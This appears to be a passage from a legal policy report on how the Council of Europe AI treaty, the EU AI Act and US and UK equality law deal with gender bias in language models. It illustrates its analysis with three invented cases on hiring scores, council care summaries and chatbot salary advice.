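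An equality law from the 1990s could go a long way towards satisfying Article 10(1) if it bans direct and indirect sex discrimination by employers and the courts apply it to decisions made with software. But it probably does not require anyone to document how a language model ranked applicants, which Article 14 calls for when a system could significantly affect human rights, or to test the model before first use, which Article 16 calls for where appropriate. A country that relied on that law alone would have gaps in its procedures, even if its definition of discrimination was sound.

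The treaty is likely to change the law on testing and documentation more than the law on equality. Even for testing and documentation, a government could issue guidance instead of legislating. Guidance would be enough only if organisations followed it, and the treaty provides only limited ways to check whether they do.

### Reports, meetings and national oversight

Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about AI in public bodies and private companies. The first report is due within two years of joining, and further reports are due periodically after that. If the treaty entered into force on 1 May 2027, the EU's first report would be due by the spring of 2029. The Conference decides on the format, so it could ask all Parties how they check hiring software for gender bias, or ask only for a general account of national AI policy.

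The Conference consists of representatives of the Parties, so governments will be assessing one another. Its powers under Article 23 are mainly to discuss and recommend:

- It can make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. It might recommend, for example, that a new version of a language model should count as a significant modification that requires fresh testing.
- It can consider additions and amendments. An amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it, so a single government can block one.
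- It can hold public hearings, which would give equality bodies and women's organisations a chance to challenge what a government had reported.
- It can help Parties to settle disputes.

The Conference cannot fine a government or order it to change a law. Article 29 requires Parties that disagree about the treaty to seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. Under this article, one government can take another to an international court only if both agree. Governments seldom start disputes about how another country treats its own residents, so Article 29 is unlikely to help a woman harmed by a council's software.

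When the United Kingdom signed, its technology minister Peter Kyle called the treaty the first "with real teeth globally", according to Computing's *UK signs AI agreement with EU and USA*. Brett Lambe, a commercial lawyer, told the magazine that monitoring was "a fairly weak form of enforcement" and that technology companies pay more attention to the threat of fines. Lambe's description fits the text better, because the treaty contains no sanctions and whether a company faces a fine depends entirely on national or EU law.

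National oversight is the strongest part of the system. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one body that oversees compliance, acts independently and impartially, and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A government could give the task to an existing equality body or data protection authority, or divide it among several bodies. A body with no technical staff or no way to obtain an employer's test results would arguably not meet the standard. But the article does not list the necessary powers, so a Party could argue that the power to advise and publish reports is enough.

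The treaty provides no international complaints procedure for individuals. A woman could try to rely on it in a national court, but her chances would depend on the country. British courts generally apply a treaty only after Parliament has written it into domestic law. Courts in some other countries can apply treaties directly, though usually only where the text is precise enough to decide a case. An instruction to governments to "adopt or maintain measures" is probably not precise enough.

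### Federal states and withdrawal

In a federation, the central government may lack the power to carry out the whole treaty. Article 33 lets a federal state reserve the right to accept only obligations that fit its division of powers. The treaty must still apply to the central government. On matters that belong to the states or provinces, the central government must tell them about the treaty, recommend it and encourage them to act.

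Canada, Switzerland and the United States could all use this clause. In the Blueprint's example of a disabled client who lost home care, a state had adopted the algorithm. If the United States joined with this reservation, its only obligation in such a case might be to recommend the treaty to the state. None of the three has entered the reservation so far, but each can still do so when it ratifies. The treaty allows no other reservation, so a Party cannot exempt itself from Article 10, even if it objects to the words "gender equality".

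Under Article 35, a Party can leave the Convention at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect within about four months of giving notice. Leaving the European Convention on Human Rights requires six months' notice, and a state cannot leave during its first five years as a party. The easy exit makes the AI treaty a weaker guarantee, but may also have made some governments more willing to sign.

### What the European Court of Human Rights can still do

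The AI treaty has no court, but the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg still decides complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 21 of the AI treaty leaves the rights in that convention untouched. The court can hear cases about software without the AI treaty, as it did in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), when it found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom police had identified and traced with facial recognition.

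The court has also dealt with formulas that disadvantage women. In *Di Trizio v. Switzerland* (2016), the authorities used a special method to calculate disability benefits for people who would have worked part-time. A woman lost her benefit under this method because officials assumed she would have reduced her hours after having children. The method was neutral on its face, but 97 per cent of the people it affected were women, and the court found discrimination. A language model that assessed benefit claims and penalised part-time work could raise much the same issue.

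The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against states, so a woman rejected by a private employer would have to argue that her country had failed to protect her. A similar argument succeeded in *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), where the court held that the British courts had not sufficiently protected the religious freedom of an employee whose airline had stopped her from wearing a visible cross. The rejected applicant would first have to take her case through the national courts, which can take years.

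She would also have to connect the discrimination with another right in the European Convention, unless her country has ratified Protocol No. 12. The most likely one is the right to respect for private life, but the court does not accept that every dispute about a job concerns private life. If she won, the court could award her compensation from the state, but it could not order a developer to retrain its model.

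The AI treaty might influence such cases indirectly. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the court held that it could interpret the European Convention in light of other international agreements, including some that the state concerned had not ratified. Judges deciding whether a government had done enough about biased software could therefore consider the testing and documentation described in Articles 14 and 16 of the AI treaty. This would not help people in Canada, Japan or the United States, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

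### The EU's reliance on the AI Act

According to a document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments share information, the treaty is to be "exclusively implemented" in the EU through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Act mostly sets uniform rules for the whole EU, which limits the requirements a member state can add. The Act's requirements are therefore what matter in practice for a company that sells a language model in the EU.

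The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. The main rule on bias is in Article 10 of the Act, not to be confused with Article 10 of the Convention. A company that trains a high-risk system must examine the training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. It must then take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

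It is less clear what this means for a firm that builds a CV-ranking product on another company's language model, because the firm has never had the original training text. It can at least examine the data it used for fine-tuning and testing. The firm must also manage risks to fundamental rights, record how it measured potentially discriminatory effects and, where appropriate, tell customers how well the system performs for particular groups. An employer could then see whether the product made more mistakes about women than about men, but the Act does not set a maximum gender gap.

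The Act also sets fines, which the Convention does not. A company that breaks the main rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties on bias. Their technical documentation must describe, where applicable, the methods they used to detect identifiable biases in their data, though free open models are largely exempt from this requirement. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning serious risks on a large scale. The Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination as a possible example, but discrimination is not among the four risks that developers must always assess under the code of practice, which they can follow to show compliance. Those risks are chemical, biological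 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could thus comply with the code without studying in detail how its model treats women and men, unless the developer itself identified discrimination as a systemic risk.

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed most of the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties in applying them to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The table lists the new dates, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises, and the dates that stayed the same.

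| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 |
| European Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
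| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before the rules began | By 2 August 2030 |

A hiring product that is on the market before 2 December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. A vendor could therefore sell an untested CV-ranking program in November 2027 and avoid the bias rules until it made such a change. Vendors often replace the language model inside a product, so the exemption may not last long if a replacement counts as a substantial modification. Vendors will have a reason to argue that it does not.

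The amendments also made it easier to look for bias. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. They must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would do, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it in time. Orrick points out that the change does not require bias detection.

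The new permission makes little difference to a simple comparison of women and men, because EU data protection law does not class a person's sex as sensitive data. An employer could already record it for testing under the ordinary rules. The permission is more useful when a test combines gender with sensitive data, for example to check whether a model rejects Black women or pregnant applicants more often than others.

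The European Union gave the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. If an independent firm builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority will normally supervise the tool while the Commission supervises the model. Two regulators could therefore have to deal with a gender bias that began in training, and each might see only part of it.

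The postponement came less than two months after the EU had ratified the Convention and promised to implement it through the Act. If the Convention entered into force on 1 May 2027, the EU would be bound for seven months before the Act's rules on hiring software applied. This gap would probably not breach Article 10, because the EU's equality directives already forbid sex discrimination at work. The EU would find it harder to show that it met Article 16 during those months, because the directives do not require anyone to test software before using it. The EU could point to its data protection rules, which require impact assessments for some high-risk uses of personal data, and to the words "where appropriate" in Article 16.

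The Convention would also affect the Act. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions, and the Court of Justice interprets EU legislation consistently with them as far as possible. A future amendment that removed the Act's rules on bias without replacing them could therefore be challenged as incompatible with the Convention.

### Does the treaty add anything?

The Convention arguably adds little to existing law. Its drafters said they did not intend to create new human rights obligations. A government can satisfy many of the articles with laws it already has and some with non-binding measures, and nobody can penalize it for doing too little. A state with strong equality law may have to change almost nothing, and one with weak law can choose modest measures or decline to join. The Parliamentary Assembly's equality committee has called for stronger regulation of gender bias, warning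 that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge" (PACE news report).

Supporters of a flexible framework can answer that a stricter treaty would have had fewer signatories. The United States and its allies had threatened not to sign if the text applied directly to private companies. Flexible wording may also last longer. The EU chose detailed rules and had to postpone many of them before they applied. The Convention's phrase "measures with a view to ensuring" equality can cover kinds of language model that don't exist yet. GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin, notes that the treaty imposes legal obligations on the states that ratify it, unlike the voluntary guidelines that came before.

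A framework treaty can become stricter over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer mainly committed governments to research and co-operation. Two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. A protocol to the AI treaty could require disparity tests for hiring software. But the ozone agreements dealt with a small group of chemicals whose effects scientists could measure, and governments agree much less about what counts as unjustified treatment of women and men. The dispute over the word "gender" in a non-binding recommendation suggests that such a protocol would be hard to negotiate.

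The treaty may also influence countries that have not joined. At the April 2026 meeting, representatives of South Korea and Egypt described it as a useful reference for their own policies, according to the Council of Europe. Such influence is difficult to measure and does not depend on the treaty being binding.

The critics are right that the treaty does not change the definition of discrimination. Their argument is weaker on procedure, because many equality laws do not require governments to ensure that AI systems are documented, tested and independently overseen. How much these requirements matter depends on who ratifies the treaty. The EU already has most of these procedures in its own law, although some do not yet apply. The treaty would change more in a country with no AI legislation, such as the United States at federal level, but the United States appears to be the signatory least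 interested in ratifying it.

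## Three cases: hiring, care records and chatbot advice

An employer, a council and a chatbot company can each use a language model in a way that leaves women worse off than men, but the women's chances of doing anything about it differ greatly. The three cases and their figures are invented. Each case raises the same four questions under the Blueprint and the Convention: does the document cover the system, is the result discrimination, what should the organisation have done, and who could make it act? Courts have decided very little about discrimination by language models, so the conclusions are legal analysis unless a named judgment settles the point.

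### Case 1: a hiring score that shortlists fewer women

A private employer receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women. A language model scores each one, and the employer interviews everyone above a threshold. The shortlist contains 100 men and 70 women, or 20 per cent of male applicants and 14 per cent of female applicants.

The simplest check is to divide the women's rate by the men's, which gives 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. The employer would have had to shortlist 80 women to reach that threshold.

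The ratio does not account for chance. If sex made no difference, both groups would have a pass rate of about 17 per cent, since 170 of the 1,000 applicants passed. Random variation would still produce gaps between the groups, with a standard deviation of about √(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. The actual gap of 6 points is 2.5 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about 1 per cent of the time. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

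The two checks can disagree, as these examples show. Half the applicants in each are women.

| Applicants | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 14% | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 14% | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 19% | 0.95 | 4.0 |

The smallest employer fails the four-fifths rule because of a difference of three people, which could easily be chance. The largest passes it comfortably, although 500 fewer women than men got an interview, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. An employer should therefore calculate both figures.

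### How much of the gap comes from gender markers

The employer now runs a name-swap test, resubmitting the 500 women's applications with men's names and pronouns. This time 75 pass instead of 70, which raises the women's pass rate from 14 to 15 per cent. Gender markers therefore account for one percentage point of the six-point gap, and something else in the applications accounts for the other five. The calculation is this simple because the employer uses a threshold. If it had a fixed number of interview places, each extra woman who passed would have displaced another applicant.

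A rise of five is weak evidence. It could mean that twelve women gained an interview and seven lost one. Even if all five changes went the same way, the McNemar test statistic would be 3.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance. The employer should repeat the test on the men's applications and try several names of each gender for every person.

Even if the average effect is small, an individual woman whose application repeatedly passes only under men's names has good evidence of discrimination.

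The other five points could come from career gaps, part-time work or real differences in qualifications. To find out, the employer can change one feature at a time. Suppose it deletes the gender markers and all employment dates, and 103 men and 88 women now pass. The gap falls to three points, the ratio rises to 0.85 and the test statistic drops to 1.2. Employment dates therefore accounted for about two of the five points, and the remaining three could be due to chance.

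The employer must then justify using the dates or stop using them. If the job requires up-to-date knowledge of tax law, the employer could ask every applicant about that directly. A woman who kept her knowledge current during two years off would then pass, and a man who had worked without a break but learned nothing new would fail.

### Who could make the employer act

The Blueprint covers hiring systems like this one. The gender markers produce different treatment, and the dates produce a different impact that the employer would have to justify. Under the Blueprint, the employer should have run these tests on past applications before launch, but nobody can enforce that.

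In the United States, a rejected woman would rely on Title VII. She would allege that the effect of the gender markers was disparate treatment, and the employer would answer that nobody intended it. Her case would be stronger if the employer had seen the test results and kept using the model unchanged.

She would allege disparate impact over the dates. Title VII normally requires her to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, but if she can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated, she may challenge the whole process. A language model's score seems to qualify, since nobody can list everything that went into it. But the employer's own test isolated one part, the penalty for career gaps, and she could challenge that by itself.

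Hiring equal numbers of women and men from the shortlist would not protect the employer from liability. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result did not excuse an earlier test that had screened out a disproportionate number of Black candidates.

The Convention, once in force, would reach a private employer only through its government's measures. In an EU country, the applicant would sue under national equality law. EU law has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British employment rule that 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women could satisfy, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap did not look considerable on its face, but that a smaller gap could count as evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years. The women in the hiring case would have much stronger evidence, with a ratio of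 0.70. The burden of proof could then shift to the employer, which would have to justify the penalty for career gaps.

### The four-fifths rule in December 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies, including the EEOC, adopted in 1978. The rule has never bound the courts. The EEOC notes in its 2026 regulatory agenda that under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

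The guidelines are now close to repeal, at least at the EEOC. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said in its announcement that employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race.

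According to the National Law Review, the office's reading would require claimants to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, and to identify an alternative that had less impact and served the employer equally well, including on cost. The women in Case 1 could not then rely on the figures of 100 and 70 alone. They would need results like those from the name-swap and career-gap tests, which only the employer has.

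The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face disparate impact claims, but should expect defendants to use the department's arguments in court. Despite its title, Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* likewise says the opinion does not mark the end of disparate impact liability. It also reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, objected, pointing to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases" in employment decisions.

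The EEOC planned to repeal its version of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to a July report in the National Law Review. Other agencies could keep using them after the repeal. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and no final rule had appeared by early December. The four-fifths rule therefore formally remains in place, but the agency best known for it no longer investigates the cases the rule was meant to identify.

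The calculation would still have a use after repeal, because a claimant can present selection rates and significance tests to a court. State legislators also favour this kind of check. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey of ways to regulate AI bias, found that the most common method was to require organisations to test, audit, report on or adjust a system's results.

The calculation requires a record of each applicant's sex, which employers may soon have less reason to keep. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that the guidelines are one reason employers collect such data, though some state laws may still require it. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC also voted in July to propose ending the annual reports on employees' sex and race that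 larger companies have filed since 1966. Those reports cover staff, not applicants, so they would not reveal the gap in Case 1, but they can show the agency which employers have unusually few women.

Even when the EEOC accepts a complaint, it rarely sues. It receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, and Littler (2026) counted about 97 substantive lawsuits in the year to September 2026, roughly one for every 900 complaints, so a rejected applicant will usually have to find her own lawyer.

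### If the men lose out

If the model instead shortlists 70 men and 100 women, and giving the men women's names raises their count to 75, the ratio is still 0.70 and the test statistic is still 2.5. This version is at least as realistic, because most recent models slightly favoured women in Gao and colleagues' hiring test.

The legal standard is also the same for men and women. Title VII protects men, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected an extra requirement that some lower courts had imposed on members of majority groups. The Blueprint's definition and EU equality law also protect both sexes.

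Career gaps are unlikely to explain why men do worse, so the employer would have to look for other causes. For example, the model might reward voluntary work with children, which more women than men may list on their CVs. If the job is in accounting, the employer would struggle to justify that preference.

The men might find the EEOC more receptive. Olson and Savage report that its chair, Andrea Lucas, has urged white men to come forward with complaints. A man who lost an interview because of his name has a complaint of disparate treatment, which the agency still investigates. But the agency has retreated from disparate impact, so a man who lost points because he had never volunteered with children would have to bring that claim himself.

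In either version, a US employer should change what the model considers for everyone, not set a lower threshold for one sex.

### Case 2: a British council's care summaries

A council in England uses a language model to summarise notes about older people. Social workers read the summaries when they decide how much home care each person needs. After a year, the council tests the model on 400 past notes, each in a female and a male version. Every note describes three serious needs, such as frequent falls, so the female and male sets each contain 1,200 needs.

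The summaries mention 1,080 of these needs (90 per cent) for men and 1,008 (84 per cent) for women. They leave out 120 needs for men and 192 for women, so they omit 60 per cent more of the women's needs. The bias resembles the one Rickman found in Gemma's summaries of real care records.

The result depends on whether the test measures the right thing. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which a discriminatory system could pass commonly used tests. A supplier might score the council's summaries for grammar and readability and find no difference between women and men, but those scores wouldn't show whether the summaries mention the falls, which a social worker needs to know about.

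Neither document binds the council. The Blueprint concerns systems that affect the American public, so it would cover a county in Ohio that used the same model, but not a council in England. The United Kingdom has signed the Convention but not ratified it. The Equality Act 2010 does bind the council, and its duties are stricter than anything in the Blueprint.

### The public sector equality duty

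Section 149 of the Equality Act requires public authorities to have "due regard" to three needs in everything they do:

- to eliminate discrimination, harassment and other conduct that the Act forbids
- to advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic, such as sex, and people who do not
- to foster good relations between those groups.

The duty applies in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has separate legislation. It also applies to private companies when they carry out public functions, such as assessing care needs for a council.

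"Due regard" is a duty about how an authority decides, and it does not guarantee a result. The courts expect an authority to consider equality in depth and with an open mind before it makes a decision, so a form filled in after the council has signed the contract is not enough. The authority must keep considering equality afterwards and cannot delegate the duty. An authority that has done this may still choose a policy with some disadvantages for women if it has good reasons.

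The most important judgment for AI is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), in which Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the police force's use of live facial recognition. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, which it regarded as commercially confidential. The Court of Appeal understood the refusal but held that it did not excuse the police. The force had breached the equality duty because it had never tried to find out, itself or through an independent check, whether the software had an unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. This was a breach even though nobody had proved that the software was biased.

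By the same reasoning, the council probably breached its duty by using the model for a year without testing whether its summaries differed for women and men, and would have done so even if the later test had found no gap. It also could not rely on a supplier's general assurance that the model was fair. It should have run the test before buying the system, and refused to buy if the supplier would not allow it.

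Now that the council knows the result, it has to take it seriously. It could try another model, have social workers read the full notes before they reduce anyone's care, or stop using summaries. It should also reassess the women whose care it decided during the year, starting with those whose summaries left out the most.

### Whether the summaries discriminate against women

The Equality Act also forbids councils to discriminate when they provide services or carry out public functions. The two versions of each note differ only in gender, so the thinner summaries look like direct discrimination, which does not require a bad motive under British law. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but the pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so he paid 75p and she paid nothing. The House of Lords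 held that the council had discriminated against him because he would have swum free if he had been a woman.

For a care summary, the same question is whether the model would have mentioned this woman's falls if she had been a man. If so, the council could not defend itself by arguing that the model saved time, because British law generally allows no justification for direct sex discrimination.

She would still have to show that the summary put her at a disadvantage. She may have lost nothing if her social worker visited her at home, noticed the problem and arranged the right care. But her claim is strong if the social worker relied on the summary and gave her six hours of care a week instead of ten. British courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to AI summaries.

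She could make the council act in two ways:

- She could claim discrimination in the county court, normally within six months. The court could award compensation, including for injury to feelings.
- She could ask the High Court to review the council's decision to use the model, promptly and at most three months after it. The court could declare the decision unlawful or set it aside, but could not award damages just for a breach of the equality duty. By the time the council tested the model, that deadline had passed for the original purchase, so she would have to challenge a later decision, such as one to keep using it.

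The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality body, can also assess whether the council has met the equality duty and order it to comply. None of these routes applies directly to the developer, so the council would have to use its contract to make the developer fix the model.

### What ratification would change

If the United Kingdom ratified the Convention and it came into force, it would apply in full to the council as a public authority. The government could cite the Equality Act, since the Council of Europe commentary accepts existing measures of this kind. The Act fits Article 10 well, and its duty to advance equality of opportunity goes some way towards meeting the article's second paragraph, on overcoming inequalities.

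The equality duty matches the rules on information and testing less closely. It does not require a council to tell an older woman that software summarised her notes, and Parliament did not mention testing when it wrote the duty. British authorities have to check software for bias mainly because of one judgment about police cameras.

### Case 3: a chatbot's salary advice

A general chatbot receives 400 pairs of requests for advice on a job offer. The requests in each pair are identical except for the user's gender. On average, it advises men to ask for $100,000 and women to ask for $96,000. The chatbot also writes 200 stories about nurses and makes the nurse a woman in 190 of them.

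The advice should be treated separately from the stories because it can cost a real person money. If a woman asks for a salary $4,000 lower, gets it and then receives a 3 per cent rise every year, she will earn about $46,000 less over ten years.

The advice probably falls under the Blueprint and meets its definition of algorithmic discrimination. Under the Convention, the company's duties would depend on how each government dealt with private companies. In both cases, whether the advice is unlawful depends on discrimination law, which legislators wrote mostly for decisions by employers, landlords and shops.

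*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a chapter written for an Oxford University Press handbook, examines how EU law applies to the output of generative AI. It sorts problematic output into three groups: content that leads to a disadvantageous decision, such as a rejected job application; harassment; and hard cases, including stereotypes and the under-representation of a group. Hacker has withdrawn a preprint of the chapter.

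Hacker and colleagues begin with two judgments about employers' public statements. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian company announced that it would not hire immigrants. In the 2020 case, a lawyer said in a radio interview that he would not employ gay people. The EU's Court of Justice treated both statements as discrimination even though no particular applicant had come forward. To count as discrimination, they write, a statement must be public, have a real link to an employer's recruitment policy, and be capable of decisively influencing hiring.

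A general chatbot's salary advice fails the first condition because the chatbot company is not the woman's prospective employer. But if the employer put the chatbot on its own careers page, and the chatbot told female applicants to expect $96,000 and male applicants $100,000, it would be communicating the employer's terms, and the women would have a strong claim against the employer.

A woman who uses the general chatbot could argue instead that she received a worse service. Hacker and colleagues consider a public chatbot a service that discrimination law can cover, and think direct discrimination may be easier to prove when a system makes concrete recommendations about what to buy or book. Advice on what salary to request seems similar. Two EU directives might apply, each with a difficulty:

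- The directive on goods and services forbids sex discrimination in services offered to the public. But it excludes media content and leaves employment matters to other directives.
- The directive on equal treatment at work covers access to vocational guidance, which could include salary advice. But it refers to "access", and the woman did get access. She got worse guidance.

The purpose of both directives supports her. A careers adviser who routinely gave women lower figures could hardly defend himself by saying he had agreed to see them. A personal answer to one user's question also looks more like advice than like media content. But no court has decided the question, and the company would also argue that she was free to ignore the suggestion.

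US law protects her less. Title VII does not cover a company's advice to its customers, and no federal statute generally forbids businesses from treating customers differently by sex, though some states do. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of every kind, and in *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985) the state's Supreme Court held that "Ladies' Day" discounts violated it. A woman in California could argue that a chatbot that gives women worse advice also violates the Act. But the Act generally requires intentional discrimination, and the chatbot company, unlike the car wash that set the discount, probably never chose the $4,000 gap.

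### Is there anything to compare the answer with?

Some scholars doubt that discrimination law can deal with generative AI at all. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that the law works by comparing a practice with a neutral baseline, and that generative AI offers no such baseline. It cites Towfigh's point that lawmakers were thinking of individual misconduct by identifiable actors.

The objection is weak for salary advice because the man's answer to the same question is a baseline and the company that runs the chatbot can be identified. The user cannot see the man's answer, but the company can, so it should have run the paired test before release and repeated it for each new version. It could then have set the chatbot to base its figure on published pay data for the job and location, without using the person's gender. An equality body with the power to test chatbots could check whether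 that had worked.

Responsibility is also fairly simple to assign when one company both builds and runs the chatbot, but harder when a bank or recruitment agency offers a chatbot built on another company's model. Hacker and colleagues write that under current EU law, the organisation that uses the system is normally liable, even if it was not at fault. They argue that the developer should be jointly liable, so that the victim could sue either company and the two could divide the cost. That would help a woman who got bad advice from a small agency with little money. It would also give the developer a reason to correct the model, which it is usually better placed to do.

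### The stories about nurses

The objection about baselines is much stronger for the stories. Hacker and colleagues list four possible standards for fair representation. Applied to the 200 stories, they give different answers:

| Standard | Stories with a female nurse |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of women and men | 100 |
| The same share as in the real profession, supposing it is 85% | 170 |
| A target that someone has chosen, such as 70% | 140 |
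| A random choice for each story, with equal odds | Usually between 86 and 114 |

The chatbot's 190 is too high by any of these standards, so we can safely call the stories stereotyped. But a court would need to know which standard the law requires, and no discrimination statute specifies one for fiction.

The stories also don't fit the existing legal categories. Hacker and colleagues conclude that stereotypes and unbalanced representation generally count as neither direct discrimination nor harassment in EU law. Their example of a stereotype, the statement that men are more boring than women, is more insulting than anything in a story about a female nurse.

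German courts have distinguished between language that includes someone awkwardly and a form that denies who the person is. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a complaint from a woman whose bank used the masculine word for "customer" in its forms, ruling that the word could include women in ordinary usage. In 2021 a court in Frankfurt found that a railway company had discriminated against a non-binary customer by offering only "Mr" and "Ms". Male readers of the nurse stories have a weaker case than either of these customers, because the chatbot has not addressed or described them.

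Harassment law could apply if the content were much worse. It requires unwanted conduct that violates someone's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment, which usually takes more than one incident. Hacker and colleagues propose that courts presume a chatbot has repeated a demeaning statement to other users unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption seems fair for an insult that follows an ordinary question, but less convincing when a user has spent an hour trying to provoke one.

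### Free expression

Any rule about what a chatbot may write has to respect freedom of expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions necessary to protect the rights of others. Hacker and colleagues note that US law gives more weight to speech, including commercial speech.

Neither the Blueprint nor the AI treaty displaces these protections. The Blueprint, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, lists freedom of speech among the civil rights that automated systems might affect, and the treaty leaves existing human rights untouched.

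A rule against giving women lower salary figures would restrict expression very little. The company could still recommend any figure, provided it did not lower the figure because the user was a woman. In the United States, the closest precedent is *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job adverts into columns for men and women. The court stressed that the hiring discrimination the adverts supported was illegal. A chatbot company could point out that asking for a low salary is legal, so the precedent only partly helps the woman.

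A chatbot's answers may not count as speech under the US Constitution. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that they did. Other courts may disagree, particularly if a company can show that it deliberately shaped the answers.

A law that fixed the share of male nurses in stories would be much harder to defend, because it would dictate the content of fiction. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites with a message she opposed. A European court might accept more regulation, but it would still ask whether a quota was necessary when milder measures were available.

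A fixed quota could also produce bad stories. In 2024 Google apologised after its Gemini model produced racially diverse images of Nazi soldiers, apparently because Google had tried to make the model's pictures more varied. In a story set in a military hospital in 1855, there may be good reason for all the nurses to be women, and a novelist who asks for a female nurse should get one.

The developer can improve the chatbot without a quota. When a user asks for a story about a nurse and gives no other details, the chatbot could vary the nurse's gender, and otherwise follow the request. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the law could require testing and auditing. A duty to count how often the nurse is a woman, and to publish the result, would interfere with expression far less than a rule about what the count should be. Schools and parents could then use the published figures to choose a chatbot.
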